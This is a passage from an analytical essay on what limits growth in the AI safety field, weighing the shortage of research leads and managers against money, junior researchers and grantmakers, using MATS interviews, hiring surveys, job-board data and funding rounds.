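So far the model has assumed plenty of money. Suppose instead that each lead or staff member costs $200,000 a year, so the 100 leads and 500 staff cost $120 million. If donors give only $100 million, the field can employ 500 people. If 100 of them are leads, the other 400 are staff, and each lead could supervise one more. Money is the limiting input here, because another lead would only add to the unused capacity for supervision.

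Then donors raise their giving to $240 million a year and keep it there, while the number of leads grows by 20% a year.

| Year | Leads | Staff they can supervise | Cost of employing them all | Left from $240 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 500 | $120 million | $120 million |
| 2 | 120 | 600 | $144 million | $96 million |
| 3 | 144 | 720 | $173 million | $67 million |
| 4 | 173 | 864 | $207 million | $33 million |
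| 5 | 207 | 1,037 | $249 million | $9 million short |

A shortage of supervisors limits growth for the first four years, and a shortage of money limits it in the fifth. If outside hires raised the growth rate to 33%, money would run short in the fourth year. A field that gets better at finding supervisors therefore needs more money sooner, and a shortage of supervisors today doesn't mean that donors can stop giving.

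Money can also affect how many leads there are. In the first year, a raise of $100,000 for each of the 100 leads would cost $10 million, a twelfth of the unspent money. If the raise halved departures, from 15% of leads a year to 7.5%, growth would rise from 20% to about 25%. Raises may not have this much effect, since some leads leave because they disagree with a strategy or are exhausted. But if organisations have unspent money and haven't tried using it to keep or attract leads, it is too early to conclude that money can't help.

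Expectations about future funding can also slow growth. In the 2020 session, someone replied to Gleave that some organisations could grow faster than his range. This person argued that founders were designing their organisations to be efficient when small because the field had only one large funder and they couldn't count on its support at a larger size. Slow growth for this reason would look much like a shortage of supervisors, but a second large donor might end it.

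### Signs of a supervisor shortage

If supervisors really are the limiting input, several signs should appear together. Each could also have another cause.

| Sign | Another possible cause | A way to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations reject able applicants | Fixed budgets or limits on headcount | See whether hiring rises soon after a new lead arrives |
| Money stays unspent | Cautious grantmakers, or too few good ideas | See whether organisations with spare supervision also struggle to get grants |
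| Senior posts stay vacant for a long time | Employers ask for too much AI safety experience, or pay too little | See whether employers turn away people who have led research well elsewhere |
| Pay for leads rises | AI companies want the same people, or leads run larger teams | Compare leads' pay with that of other researchers whom AI companies want |
| Output per person falls as teams grow | Newer recruits are weaker, or the easier questions have run out | See whether output recovers when each lead has fewer juniors |

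Rejected applicants are the most visible sign of a shortage of supervisors, but also the easiest to misread, because organisations turn people away for other reasons too. MATS Research found that some large organisations clearly had the capacity to grow but could not hire because of internal rules on headcount. In surveys reported by 80,000 Hours in *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value on their previous hire* (2018), the typical leader of an effective altruist organisation would have given up several hundred thousand dollars in donations to keep a recent junior hire, and millions to keep a senior one. Yet these organisations were hiring only gradually. A shortage of supervisors would explain this, since the recent hire is already trained and the next one would need someone's time. But a very selective organisation would also value its staff highly and hire slowly.

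Money may go unspent because of donors' choices. Kidd, who runs an organisation that depends on grants, argues that AI safety grantmakers have slowed the growth of new organisations, sometimes on purpose. Unspent money would also include Anthropic shares that employees cannot yet sell and gifts waiting in donor-advised funds, but neither would be evidence that charities lack supervisors.

A long vacancy could also mean that an employer is rejecting suitable candidates. *I think, realistically, EA hasn't bottlenecked by talent for a long time*, a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that many organisations with money don't hire because they doubt they could manage more people. That supports the argument that a shortage of supervisors limits growth, but the comment blames the way these organisations choose senior staff. It claims that a candidate with a couple of years in effective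 altruist jobs can be chosen over someone with much more experience and responsibility elsewhere. If this is common, employers could fill some of these posts by changing their requirements. However, the comment is one person's impression, and familiarity with the field may be a good reason to prefer the less experienced candidate as a research lead.

Higher pay for leads is weaker evidence of a shortage because AI companies compete for many of the same people. Leads' pay could also rise just because their teams have grown, even if leads are no harder to find. Rosen (1982) argues in *Authority, Control, and the Distribution of Earnings* that a talented person at the top makes everyone below more productive, and that this supports very high pay in large organisations.

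Falling output is the hardest sign to measure because people disagree about what counts as good work. In a comment on Kidd's post, Oliver Habryka, who was a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund alongside Gleave, wrote that the typical MATS participant had been getting worse for several cohorts and that many could no longer explain why AI might threaten humanity's existence. Kidd disagreed, saying that mentors' ratings, job placements and scores on a coding test had all improved, but he accepted that more mentors now cared mainly about carrying out experiments well. Each could be right about the skill he has in mind. Even if participants have been getting worse, the cause could be whom MATS selects rather than how many people each mentor supervises.

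Employers' spending may be more informative than their statements. *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, another forum post, asks why more funding doesn't go to middle management, induction and training if organisations can't absorb the people they need. One answer is that training is slow and teams under pressure put it off. Another is that employers don't believe a shortage of managers is what limits them.

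The best evidence would come from organisations where only one input changes. If a lead joins a team that already has money and good applicants, and the team soon hires several juniors who do well, a lack of supervision was probably limiting its growth. The Anthropic donations could provide the opposite test from spring 2027. If supervisors are the limit, organisations that receive much more money but no new leads should hardly grow. If they hire quickly anyway and their research stays as good, money was the limit.

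## What employers and hiring rounds show

In early 2024, MATS staff set out to check a claim they often heard, that a lack of research leadership was the main constraint on AI safety. Yams and colleagues interviewed 31 people, for 30 minutes to two hours each, about the staff that organisations needed. They concluded that the claim was "somewhat, though not entirely, accurate". It applied mostly to mid-sized organisations that wanted more leadership capacity, and even these often valued a candidate's people skills more than their ideas.

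Other groups have since asked employers similar questions. Employers agree that experienced people are hard to find, but disagree about which jobs need them. Most of the evidence for a shortage of research supervisors comes from MATS, while employers who spoke to other groups more often mentioned chiefs of staff and other senior operators.

### Managers for growing teams

Yams and colleagues ranked needs by type of organisation. Non-profits with fewer than ten staff and the safety teams of frontier AI companies gave first place to Iterators, fast experimenters who work within an existing agenda. Only organisations with 10 to 30 staff gave first place to Amplifiers, who manage projects and other researchers. The ranking leaves out governance organisations because Yams and colleagues weren't confident they had enough information about them.

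The ranking reflects how urgently employers need each type of researcher, which may not match how many they want to hire. In the comments on the post, yams wrote that many interviewees had asked for something like 50 more Iterators, 10 Amplifiers to manage them and one or two Connectors. An organisation of 15 people could want five times as many Iterators as Amplifiers and still need an Amplifier first, because nobody has time to supervise the Iterators. Yams thought that each research agenda could probably absorb more than 100 Iterators if it weren't for a shortage of managers and, to a lesser extent, money. This direct comparison supports the claim that supervision was scarcer than money, but it is one interviewer's reading of anonymous conversations.

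Yams also estimated that a manager is worth roughly 2.5 to 5 employees, because one manager makes room for 5 to 10 more Iterators and is responsible for about half of what the team produces. This holds only if the organisation could not have hired those Iterators without the manager and can find them once it has one. The figure of one half is also a guess, and a manager would add much less at an organisation where a research lead still had to check every experiment.

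Someone on Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models, objected that AI companies did not all need Iterators most. The team had written in April 2024 that managers were its most important hire and that a lack of them was likely to limit its growth. It was struggling to fill the post because it wanted someone with a background in research or engineering, experience managing people and projects, and enthusiasm for the team's agenda. This is good evidence that a shortage of managers can hold back a team with plenty of money. But the team already had its agenda, so it was looking for a research manager rather than a research lead.

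Yams predicted that Anthropic would lower its requirements if the problem became serious, as several growing organisations had already done. Many organisations also promote managers from staff who have been there for more than a year. These promotions never appear as vacancies, even if the team loses a good experimenter it could hardly spare.

### Scarce supervisors and selective employers

MATS interviewed employers again in the last quarter of 2025. John Teichman carried out all 23 interviews, mostly with founders, hiring managers and team or programme leads, and wrote up the results. This time, MATS called the lack of research leads and mentors "a major bottleneck" for technical organisations, even those with money, but it didn't report how many interviewees had mentioned it.

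The interviews are more informative about how the shortage changes hiring. A recruit who needs a lot of help takes time from the people who have least to spare, so a bad hire can do an organisation more harm than an unfilled post. Employers most trust their own experience of working with a candidate, or that of a colleague whose judgement they know, which interviewees found far more informative than credentials, job interviews or even publications. Ordinary academic references hardly helped because, as one interviewee put it, "every professor says their students are brilliant".

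Fellowships are important to employers as well as to fellows, because a mentor who has watched someone work for three months can tell an employer how quickly they run experiments and whether they notice their own mistakes. A good candidate who has never worked with anyone the employer knows is at a serious disadvantage.

Selective hiring can also prolong the shortage. Each organisation saves its supervisors' time by leaving others to train juniors, but if they all do this, fewer juniors get the experience they need to become supervisors. In the growth model above, this would reduce the share of staff who become leads each year.

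Interviewees suggested several improvements that partly conflict. Some wanted to watch candidates for longer than a three-month fellowship allows. Others wanted four-week trials to assess four or five times as many people, though these would produce less research. Both would still need someone senior to judge the work. Another suggestion was for mentors to fill in a standard evaluation of each fellow's research taste, speed, communication and independence. This seems to require less extra work, because mentors have usually formed these judgements anyway and several employers could use the same evaluation.

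The two MATS studies found organisations short of managers in 2024 and of senior researchers by the end of 2025. The difference could reflect a real change, since a field that trains many more juniors will need more people to supervise them. But it may also come from changes in the study, because the later one had a different interviewer, spoke to a different set of people and included more governance organisations. When a commenter asked whether anybody had checked how well the 2024 findings had held up, the reply was that MATS had not formally done so.

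In both studies, technical employers mostly wanted more Iterators, and they wanted more Amplifiers as the field grew. Organisations can be short of experienced experimenters and supervisors at the same time, since someone who needs almost no supervision is especially valuable when supervision is scarce. Employers in the governance interviews, which were fewer, said that many technically strong candidates did not understand how governments make policy, and they wanted people who had worked in government.

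### Chiefs of staff and other generalists

In 2025, Conor Barnes and Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours asked 38 people who run organisations working on AI risk whom they would hire in the coming years, how applicants could prepare and which qualities were hardest to find. According to *Survey results* (2025), employers struggled to find good chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers and European citizens who knew about AI. The list does not include research leads or research managers.

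The absence of research leads from Barnes's article is only weak evidence against a shortage. He wrote it as a newsletter for job hunters and chose which suggestions to share. He ends by reassuring readers that they don't need ten or more years of experience to contribute, and reporting a shortage of people with that much research experience would not have fitted that message well. Still, if most of the 38 leaders had named research leads as their hardest hire, it would be odd for him to leave this out.

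In its July 2026 review of jobs that help organisations grow, 80,000 Hours cites two surveys, one of its own and one by a grantmaker, in which employers had most trouble filling senior management and operations posts. These included chief operating officers, chiefs of staff, directors of operations, and senior programme or people managers. Its own survey is probably the 2025 one that Barnes (2025), in *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*, calls an "AI safety talent survey", since the review uses the same term. Most of the listed posts are for senior operators. A senior people manager could be a research manager, but none of the posts is clearly for a research lead.

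The review first describes these as the posts employers struggled most to fill, and later as the ones employers saw as the most important bottleneck to growth. The hardest post to fill may not be the one that limits growth. For example, an organisation might search for a director of operations for a year while its founder copes well enough with the work, but be unable to take on another researcher because nobody can supervise one. Employers who answered a question about difficult hires may not have considered this difference.

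These jobs are hard to fill partly because few people want them. An expert told 80,000 Hours that good programme managers were much harder to find than researchers because fewer candidates were interested. In its January article, 80,000 Hours said research managers were scarce for the same reason, because people who care about AI safety generally want to do research themselves. Better pay and more recognition might change some of their minds, so this kind of shortage may be easier to fix than one caused by the years it takes to learn the job.

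The most specific figures on applicants come from Kairos and Constellation, which both train people for the field. Kairos supports student AI safety groups, and Constellation gives researchers office space and runs programmes for them. In April 2026, they wrote that they had spoken with about 30 leaders of AI safety organisations over six months. Many employers had told them that a research vacancy attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while other vacancies often get hundreds of applicants but only zero to five qualified ones. The leaders said the hardest posts to fill were outside research.

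These figures depend on what counts as qualified. Kairos and Constellation require general competence, a strong commitment to the mission and meaningful context. Someone who has run a department of 50 people but knows little about AI safety would not count, so the figures partly measure how few experienced managers have heard of the field. Kairos and Constellation accept that such people can do well in finance, law or personnel, but think programme managers and other generalists need enough context to spot opportunities an outsider would miss.

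A more serious problem is that Kairos and Constellation give a single figure for all research vacancies. Dozens of qualified people may apply for a junior post while hardly anyone suitable applies to lead a team. If dozens of qualified people also applied for leadership posts, organisations would have no shortage of research leads, but the combined figure doesn't show whether they do.

Kairos and Constellation's list of scarce people includes founders of new research organisations, a group neither MATS study ranked. This is the closest any of these employers come to saying that too few people could start new organisations. However, the list also includes communications staff, recruiters and grantmakers, and the post doesn't show how often people mentioned founders. Kairos and Constellation mostly attribute the wider shortage to the kind of training on offer. They expected research fellowships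 to train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, and programmes for other jobs to train about 300.

BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* is based on conversations with hiring managers in technical research, policy and communications. The managers' main difficulty was finding people who care about AI risk and can take charge of a piece of work without much help. BlueDot combined their answers into several profiles, including one of a research lead who has taken good research from start to publication, is a recognised expert, asks questions that open up new directions and has a strong professional network.

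The profile doesn't mention supervising anyone. By contrast, BlueDot's lead engineer has managed and grown teams and can help a junior colleague who is stuck. The profiles are only illustrations, but they suggest that some employers who ask for a "lead" want an excellent researcher who can work without supervision. Such a hire wouldn't add capacity to supervise juniors.

### What employers advertise

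Job advertisements avoid some of these problems because they show what employers were prepared to pay for. In *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (2026), Weronika Zurek, who works on recruiting and training people for AI safety, analysed advertisements from the 80,000 Hours job board from March 2023 to March 2026. The board's staff label each job with the main skills it needs, and 43% had the research label and 14% the management label.

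Only 148 posts, 4% of the total, had both the research and management labels. This group should contain most advertised jobs for research leads and research managers, though it also includes some in policy research. Twenty-four were at the UK's AI Security Institute. For each post with both labels, there were nearly ten research posts without the management label. The interviewees yams described wanted five Iterators for each Amplifier, so employers seem to advertise about half as many managers per researcher as those interviewees wanted.

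Several explanations could account for this gap. Employers may promote their own managers or approach people privately, and Zurek suspects that the board misses many senior posts. Employers may think one person can supervise ten researchers, or they may want managers less than they told MATS. The figures don't show which explanation is right, but they don't fit well with the idea that organisations are publicly and urgently seeking many research managers.

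Zurek also analysed 349 leadership posts. Just over half needed management skills, and about a third needed operations skills. Only 8.6% (about 30 posts) had the research label. She concludes that turning researchers into leaders is "likely not the way to go". That goes too far for research organisations, because she identified leadership posts by words in the title such as "Chief", "Head", "Director" and "Founder". Her search would include a chief operating officer or a head of research, but miss a Research Lead or Research Manager. The result is better evidence about executives than about research managers, and it fits the surveys in which employers wanted senior operators.

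Counts of job advertisements measure demand, not shortage. A post that an employer fills in three weeks counts as much as one that stays open for a year. Some advertisements cover several jobs, and employers advertise some jobs more than once. Measuring a shortage would require a record of when each post closed and whether the employer filled it.

### Inside two hiring rounds

Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, published an unusually detailed account of one hiring round. In February 2018 it advertised for generalist research analysts to help assess its past grants and decide which causes to support. These were not AI safety research posts, but the round is still useful evidence because Open Philanthropy hired only a few of its many good applicants despite having plenty of money.

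The figures come from Muehlhauser, in *Reflections on Our 2018 Generalist Research Analyst Recruiting*. Luke Muehlhauser led the round.

| Stage | Number of people |
|---|---|
| Very strong CV and apparent commitment to the mission | More than 100 |
| Best results on the work tests | 58 |
| Invited to a three-month paid trial | 17 |
| Took part in the trial | 12 |
| Hired | 5, including one without a trial |

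Muehlhauser suspected that several of the applicants Open Philanthropy turned away could excel there in future. But the organisation couldn't quickly tell who was suitable, and it couldn't make good use of most of those it rejected. Much of the work was new, so the organisation had no finished examples to show people and no settled idea of what good work looked like. In most cases, the people running the round were unsure whether a candidate would fit until about two months into the trial. Muehlhauser expected that good training materials and examples could take years to complete.

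This supports part of the argument for a shortage of supervisors. Open Philanthropy was short of capacity to assess and train people, which takes up senior staff's time. More applicants would not have helped, and money was not the limit, since it recommended well over $100 million in grants that year while deliberately keeping other money in reserve. But a manager with good coaching skills would not have solved the problem, because somebody first had to work out what the analysts should do, which is closer to a research lead's job. A new research organisation without a settled agenda could easily have the same difficulty.

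The account also shows how much employers rely on people they already know. Of the 58 applicants who did best on the tests, 90% had heard about the job from several sources in Open Philanthropy's existing networks, and none came from its approaches to strangers. Open Philanthropy graded the work tests without knowing whose they were, so this wasn't simply favouritism, although one test may have given an advantage to people who already knew certain ideas. Three of the five people it hired might never have applied without personal encouragement. If senior researchers also need encouragement to apply, a lack of good applicants for a research lead's post does not prove that there are no suitable people.

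According to Karnofsky's *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019*, the round took most of the year, from the announcement in February to the last hires in December. Afterwards Open Philanthropy decided to give far fewer people a trial each year and to tailor each trial to the person. The employers in MATS's 2025 interviews responded to limited capacity in much the same way, by looking closely at a small number of candidates.

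In May 2018, Open Philanthropy also brought in a senior operator, Beth Jones, as director of operations. She had been chief operating officer of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, and her arrival freed Morgan Davis to start building a team to evaluate the organisation's impact. Karnofsky doesn't say how long the search took, and a well-known funder can attract people whom a new non-profit can't. But the case shows that hiring a senior operator from outside can free existing staff for work closer to research.

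Apollo Research, which Hobbhahn founded in 2023, is a more typical new organisation. That year it advertised for people to test AI models for signs of deception. It planned to make two to four offers, "depending on funding and fit". Two researchers were already leading this work, with advice from Hobbhahn, so the hires would have added one or two people for each of them.

Those are small numbers for a lead to supervise, and the advertisement mentions money as a possible limit but not supervision. Phrases like this are common in job advertisements, so this is weak evidence. Apollo may also have planned a small round because its founders wanted to spend their time on research. Still, at this stage it seems to have had supervisors before it was sure it could afford more staff. The surveys of established employers can easily miss this situation.

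### How independent the evidence is

Several of these studies share sources, and their publishers often offer a remedy for the shortage they describe, so the studies provide less evidence than their number suggests.

| Source | Whom it drew on | Job or quality it found scarce | What the publisher offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yams and colleagues, 2024 | 31 interviewees | Research managers, at organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Fellowships for researchers |
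| MATS, late 2025 | 23 interviewees | Research leads and mentors | Fellowships for researchers |
| 80,000 Hours, 2025 | 38 leaders | Chiefs of staff, policy experience | Careers advice and a job board |
| Kairos and Constellation, 2026 | About 30 leaders | Senior operators, other generalists, founders | A new programme for generalists |
| BlueDot | More than 10 hiring managers | People who can lead work independently | An introductory course |

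Kairos and Constellation announced a three-month residency for generalists in the same post where they called generalists the field's most severe shortage. BlueDot calls a lack of context the biggest barrier for capable newcomers, then recommends its own free course as the way to get it. These claims may still be right, since people often start a programme because they have seen a need for it, and these organisations talk to many employers. But each organisation is likely to notice the shortage it knows how to address.

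MATS's 2025 study ends by asking for donations, but its main finding, that supervisors are scarce, is awkward for a programme that mostly trains junior researchers. If organisations can't absorb the juniors they already have, a donor might reasonably ask why MATS should train more. MATS concludes that programmes should develop people who can work independently and eventually mentor others. Its interests probably affect this recommendation more than they affect the finding about supervisors.

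The reliance on one person, Ryan Kidd, is a bigger concern. He managed and edited the 2024 study, gave advice and editorial help on the 2025 one, and is the main source for the January article in which 80,000 Hours called research management a substantial bottleneck. 80,000 Hours says other leaders have told it similar things, but it doesn't say who or how many. Kidd sees a great many researchers and employers, so his view deserves attention, but it should count as one opinion however often it appears.

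The employers interviewed probably overlap too. McAleese estimates that the field had only about 1,100 full-time equivalents in 2025, so anyone interviewing 30 leaders will soon reach people others have also interviewed. Adding up the interviews would count some of them several times. Even the size of the field is uncertain. Kairos and Constellation put the number of researchers at a few thousand, several times McAleese's figure for technical research.

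Zurek tried to bring this material together in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of the posts and documents she could find from roughly the previous three years. She found anecdotes about a shortage of leaders and founders, but no systematic data to confirm or refute it. Her intuition is that the field needs more leaders, because senior people are scarce in most kinds of work and she has heard of a few organisations that took a long time to find a leader. Zurek had been in the field for only four months, and she asked more experienced people, including Kidd, to comment on a draft. She warns that her review relies heavily on Kidd, MATS and staff at Coefficient Giving.

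She also points out that a shortage of leaders could be hard to see. When an organisation can't replace a leader who has left, one of its researchers may take over out of a sense of duty. The post is then filled, but the organisation has one fewer researcher and possibly a poor manager. A count of open posts would not show this, or the founder who does all four jobs.

There is even less evidence about founders. Zurek guesses that people start a few dozen AI safety organisations a year at most, and she found no solid evidence that there are too few founders. The field might have enough potential founders but too little support for them. Incubators, which help people start organisations, are well placed to find out, because they see the applicants who have a promising plan but nobody able to lead the research. Zurek knew of no incubator that had published anything about a shortage of promising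 founders.

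## Are money, junior researchers, grantmakers or ideas scarcer?

Even if good research leads are hard to find, a shortage of something else may limit new organisations first. In 2026, AI safety has more junior applicants than it can train and more money than its funders can give away, though many organisations still can't get grants. Funders say they lack grantmakers, and some critics say the field lacks ideas that would justify growth. Both are partly shortages of the same people who could lead research.

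### Junior researchers

MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, when it first took open applications, but only 4.3% in summer 2025, Kidd wrote in the comments on *AI safety undervalues founders*. The later figure counts everyone who started an application; about 7% of those who completed every stage got in. MATS's *Summer 2025* puts that cohort at 98 fellows, so roughly 2,300 people must have started an application and 1,400 finished. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025), written by an applicant, gives a figure of 8% for winter 2026, but only as hearsay. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Zurek reports that many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants.

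These rates exaggerate how hard it is to get into the field because many people apply to several programmes. Suppose 2,000 people apply to the same six fellowships, each with 80 places. Each fellowship accepts 4% of applicants, but if nobody takes two places, 480 people (24%) become fellows. The winter applicant spent 22 hours on MATS alone, including 13 on applications to particular mentors, and reached a work test but received no offer. They advise others to polish their general MATS answers, since most fellowships ask similar questions.

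Repeat applications also make the pool weaker. Strong candidates get an offer and stop applying, while many of those rejected apply again next season. A programme that accepts 4% of applicants may therefore be turning away fewer good researchers than it seems.

The best evidence that good juniors are scarce is Zurek's finding that many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for. These include at least a few of the 15 to 20 policy and governance fellowships, most of which had plenty of applicants. She thinks these programmes may struggle to find people who meet their basic requirements. But they may also fail to recognise such people. Some fellowships get thousands of applications per cohort, so staff have little time for each one, and even the best selection methods predict job performance only moderately well. Other programmes seem to be full. *How to properly reject AI safety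 fellowship applicants*, a forum post updated in September 2026, starts from the premise that far more people apply than organisations have room for.

The number of people who finish fellowships is more informative than the number who apply. The estimate of 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026 is about twice McAleese's figure of 1,100 people working in the whole field in 2025. If the field grows by 25% a year, which is Kidd's estimate for working researchers, it would add 275 jobs in a year. Even if it has 3,000 researchers, one reading of Kairos and Constellation's "few thousand", it would add only 750. People who leave also create vacancies, and some fellows do several programmes or go back to university, but it's still hard to see how the field could employ most of this year's fellows.

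According to Zurek, MATS reports that 80% of its pre-2025 participants went on to work in AI safety. Zurek doubts that fellowships as a whole do better and sees reasons they might do worse. If 80% of the 2026 graduates found such work, they would outnumber everyone McAleese counted.

More juniors would therefore add little at present, unless they could work without much supervision. Employers do want more such people, but someone who can choose a sensible experiment and notice when it has failed already has some of the skills a research lead needs. A shortage of independent juniors is therefore not really a rival explanation.

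### Mentors whom MATS turns away

MATS's acceptance rate for mentors fell from 100% in summer 2022 to 27% for winter 2026, which counts against the claim that supervisors are scarce. Much of the fall seems to have come after summer 2025, when 115 people applied to be mentors and MATS had 57, about half as many. The rate would fall from there to 27% if applications nearly doubled and the number of mentors stayed the same.

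Mentors do not seem to have limited the size of the next summer's cohort. MATS's *Summer 2026* announced 100 mentors and 120 fellows, its largest cohort so far. Mentors had increased by 75% in a year but fellows by only 22%, so fellows per mentor fell from 1.7 to 1.2. If a shortage of mentors had limited the cohort, MATS would probably have given each mentor more fellows. Part of the fall may come from how MATS counts mentors, since some projects in its largest stream have co-mentors as well as a primary mentor.

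Each fellow needs a stipend, a desk and some of a research manager's time, and any of these may run out sooner than mentors. At Filan's ratio of six fellows per manager, 120 fellows need 20 managers. MATS scheduled an autumn cohort for 2026, from 28 September to 4 December, which adds places without requiring more desks.

MATS may also reject good mentors for reasons unrelated to their ability. Kidd says it considers research diversity when selecting mentors, so it might turn down a good researcher whose topic it already covers. A commenter on his post claims that MATS has dropped nearly all the mentors who worked on the real technical problems and replaced them with people working on easier, useless ones. If that is right, some of the rejected mentors are people the field should want to lead research. The 27% depends partly on MATS's views about which research matters.

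Mentoring is also a much smaller commitment than leading a team. MATS tells fellows to expect at least an hour a week with their mentor. At the Alignment Research Center, a small non-profit that tries to explain mathematically how neural networks behave, two or three hours is not uncommon. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda has worked with about 60 MATS fellows. An Anthropic employee would have to leave the company to found an organisation, but can mentor someone for an hour a week while keeping the job, with MATS handling the rest.

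The mentor applications show that many people are willing to supervise a project part-time if someone else does the organising. That counts against the strongest claim about a supervisor shortage, that nobody has time to supervise another junior researcher.

Kidd bases part of his case on growth rates. At the rates in the corrected version of his post, applications to mentor at MATS would grow nearly 11-fold over three years and applications to become a fellow nearly 6-fold, while the number of working researchers would only double.

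Before the correction, Kidd's post put growth in mentor applications at 1.5-fold a year, instead of 2.2-fold, with fellow applications growing faster. Those figures implied that mentors were becoming scarcer relative to would-be fellows, but the corrected figures imply the opposite. In both versions, Kidd concluded that training programmes and founders were the main constraints on the field's growth. The gap between applications and jobs shows that something other than a lack of interest limits the field, but a shortage of money, research leads or suitable applicants could also explain the gap. Kidd calls the post "hot takes" with less evidence than he would like and acknowledges his conflict of interest as the founder of an AI safety organisation.

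### Money

Money most clearly limited organisations at the end of 2022, when FTX collapsed. An organisation that had hired staff because the FTX Future Fund had promised it a grant still had people to supervise and work for them to do, but it could no longer count on paying them, and another research lead would not have helped. Funding remained tight in places. Apollo's job offers in 2023 depended on it, and the smallest organisations that yams and colleagues heard from in 2024 were usually short of money, while larger ones wanted managers.

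Even then, a lack of grantmakers was also a problem. According to a post by Bergal that Zurek cites, the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes many small grants, was seriously short of staff in 2023, partly because its fund managers kept leaving. An applicant waiting months for an answer would struggle to tell whether the fund lacked money or people to read the proposal.

The Alignment Project provides the best recent evidence that sound proposals can still lack money. This international fund, led by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), launched in July 2025 with just over £15 million for research on making AI systems do what people intend. It received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Staff assessed them all and shortlisted 101. Those applicants worked with AISI on their plans and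 budgets before expert reviewers and a board made the final choice. By then new donors had raised the total to £27 million, and the fund supported 60 projects.

The average grant was therefore about £450,000. At that size, the original £15 million would have paid for about 33 projects. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of the extra money, enough for about 12. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reports that OpenAI said its gift simply increased the number of vetted projects that could get support. If so, the project already had more proposals that met its standard than it could afford, and a shortage of money limited the number of grants in this round.

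It is less clear whether money was still the limit after the extra donations. Funding the other 41 shortlisted proposals at the average grant size would have cost about £18 million, but some may not have been good enough to fund. Most of the 800 applications didn't reach the shortlist, so the number of applications greatly overstates how much good research was waiting for money.

The Alignment Project also differs from a new organisation in that its applicants brought their own research leads, which is partly why money was scarce. Two of the three projects that AISI describes in detail belong to established professors, including the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, and the physicists Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford. The third belongs to LawZero, a non-profit that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio founded. These people have supervised research for many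 years. Some of them may lack knowledge of AI safety, and UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* offers grantees an alignment expert to discuss ideas with throughout the project. The result is good news for donors who want to pay existing academic groups to work on AI safety, but it is weak evidence about whether they could find leads for new groups.

AISI promised another round for summer 2026. By August it said on its website that applications were closed and a similar programme was unlikely that year, though it expected to offer other academic grants. An organisation that had planned its hiring around the second round would have needed other funding.

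Coefficient Giving has the opposite problem. Luke Muehlhauser, who led its 2018 hiring round, expects it to give about $1 billion to AI work in 2026 from its main funder, Good Ventures, which is Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. The figure comes from his *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), a call for job applicants. At the $200,000 per person in the growth model above, $1 billion would employ 5,000 people for a year, more than four times McAleese's count. This is only a rough guide to scale, because grants also pay for computing, campaigns and several years of work at once. But a field with that much money available can't be short of it overall, even before Anthropic's donors give anything.

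Individual organisations can still be short of money. Scott Alexander, a blogger who sometimes helps the Survival and Flourishing Fund decide on grants, replied to Muehlhauser's post that he could immediately name five organisations able to use another $10 million each: Apollo, METR, MATS, Palisade and Tarbell. He asked why, if grantmakers were so scarce, Coefficient Giving couldn't just send money to obvious candidates like these.

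Muehlhauser didn't discuss the five, but gave several reasons why a good organisation might have a funding gap:

| Reason | What is scarce |
|---|---|
| The organisation wants less of its money to come from Coefficient Giving | Other donors |
| It could use more money well, but not well enough to meet Coefficient Giving's standard | Very good uses of money |
| It found new uses for money soon after its last grant, and staff can't keep checking | Grantmakers |
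| It is waiting for Coefficient Giving to consider a larger grant | Grantmakers |

The first reason applies especially well to Anthropic's donors, since their money would diversify funding. According to Zurek, Coefficient Giving also doesn't fund certain whole groups of projects because of constraints on how it positions itself, and good work in those areas may depend on other funders. Funders and incubators usually want evidence that a new organisation's founder is credible, which founders usually get through the selective research programmes. A capable manager from outside those programmes may therefore lack money even while funders say they have too much, which would make a shortage of founders look worse than it is.

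### Grantmakers

Julian Hazell, a former AI safety grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, roughly estimates that 30 to 60 people worldwide do this work. Zurek reports Hazell as saying that they distribute hundreds of millions of dollars a year and often leave promising opportunities unfunded because they don't have time for them. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* says that other major funders have the same problem and that the field needs dozens more grantmakers.

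Muehlhauser makes the strongest case that grantmakers are scarcer than money. He expects a new grantmaker to direct at least $30 million in the first year, and plausibly over $100 million. If Coefficient Giving hires one fewer person, that money usually goes unspent for another year. Coefficient Giving had to close one of its open calls for proposals to free staff for other work, and it often hires fewer people in a round than it planned.

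A commenter who compared the number of grantmakers with the size of the field doubted that grantmakers were scarce. Extrapolating McAleese's figures gives about 1,400 workers in 2026, or 28 for each grantmaker if there are 50 grantmakers. Many of those workers are employed by companies or governments and don't need grants, and many grants are renewals, so the workload doesn't sound overwhelming. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that the number of people who could work on AI safety with funding mattered more than the number who already did, and also thought that 1,400 was too low.

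Grantmakers now spend much of their time creating new projects. Muehlhauser's team identifies a gap, designs an organisation to fill it and looks for a founder, which takes far more staff time per dollar than answering applications. He acknowledges that founders are scarce too, but says grantmakers can find more by searching for longer, often outside their own networks. On this view, founders are scarce partly because too few people are looking for them.

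Another commenter pointed out that when a funder has plenty of money but few strong applicants, more grantmakers will help only if they can create good projects that would not otherwise exist. Muehlhauser, who was advertising jobs on his team at the time, reports "strong success" at this so far, but gives no figures for how many potential founders the team approached, how many agreed or how their organisations turned out. Without those figures, it's hard to judge how many founders another grantmaker would recruit.

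If the new grantmakers succeed, they will soon need more research leads. At $200,000 per person, $30 million would pay 150 people, enough for 25 teams of one lead and five staff. Some of the money would go to policy work, computing and organisations that already have leads, so fewer than 25 new leads would be needed. But hiring one grantmaker is much easier than finding even ten people who can lead research.

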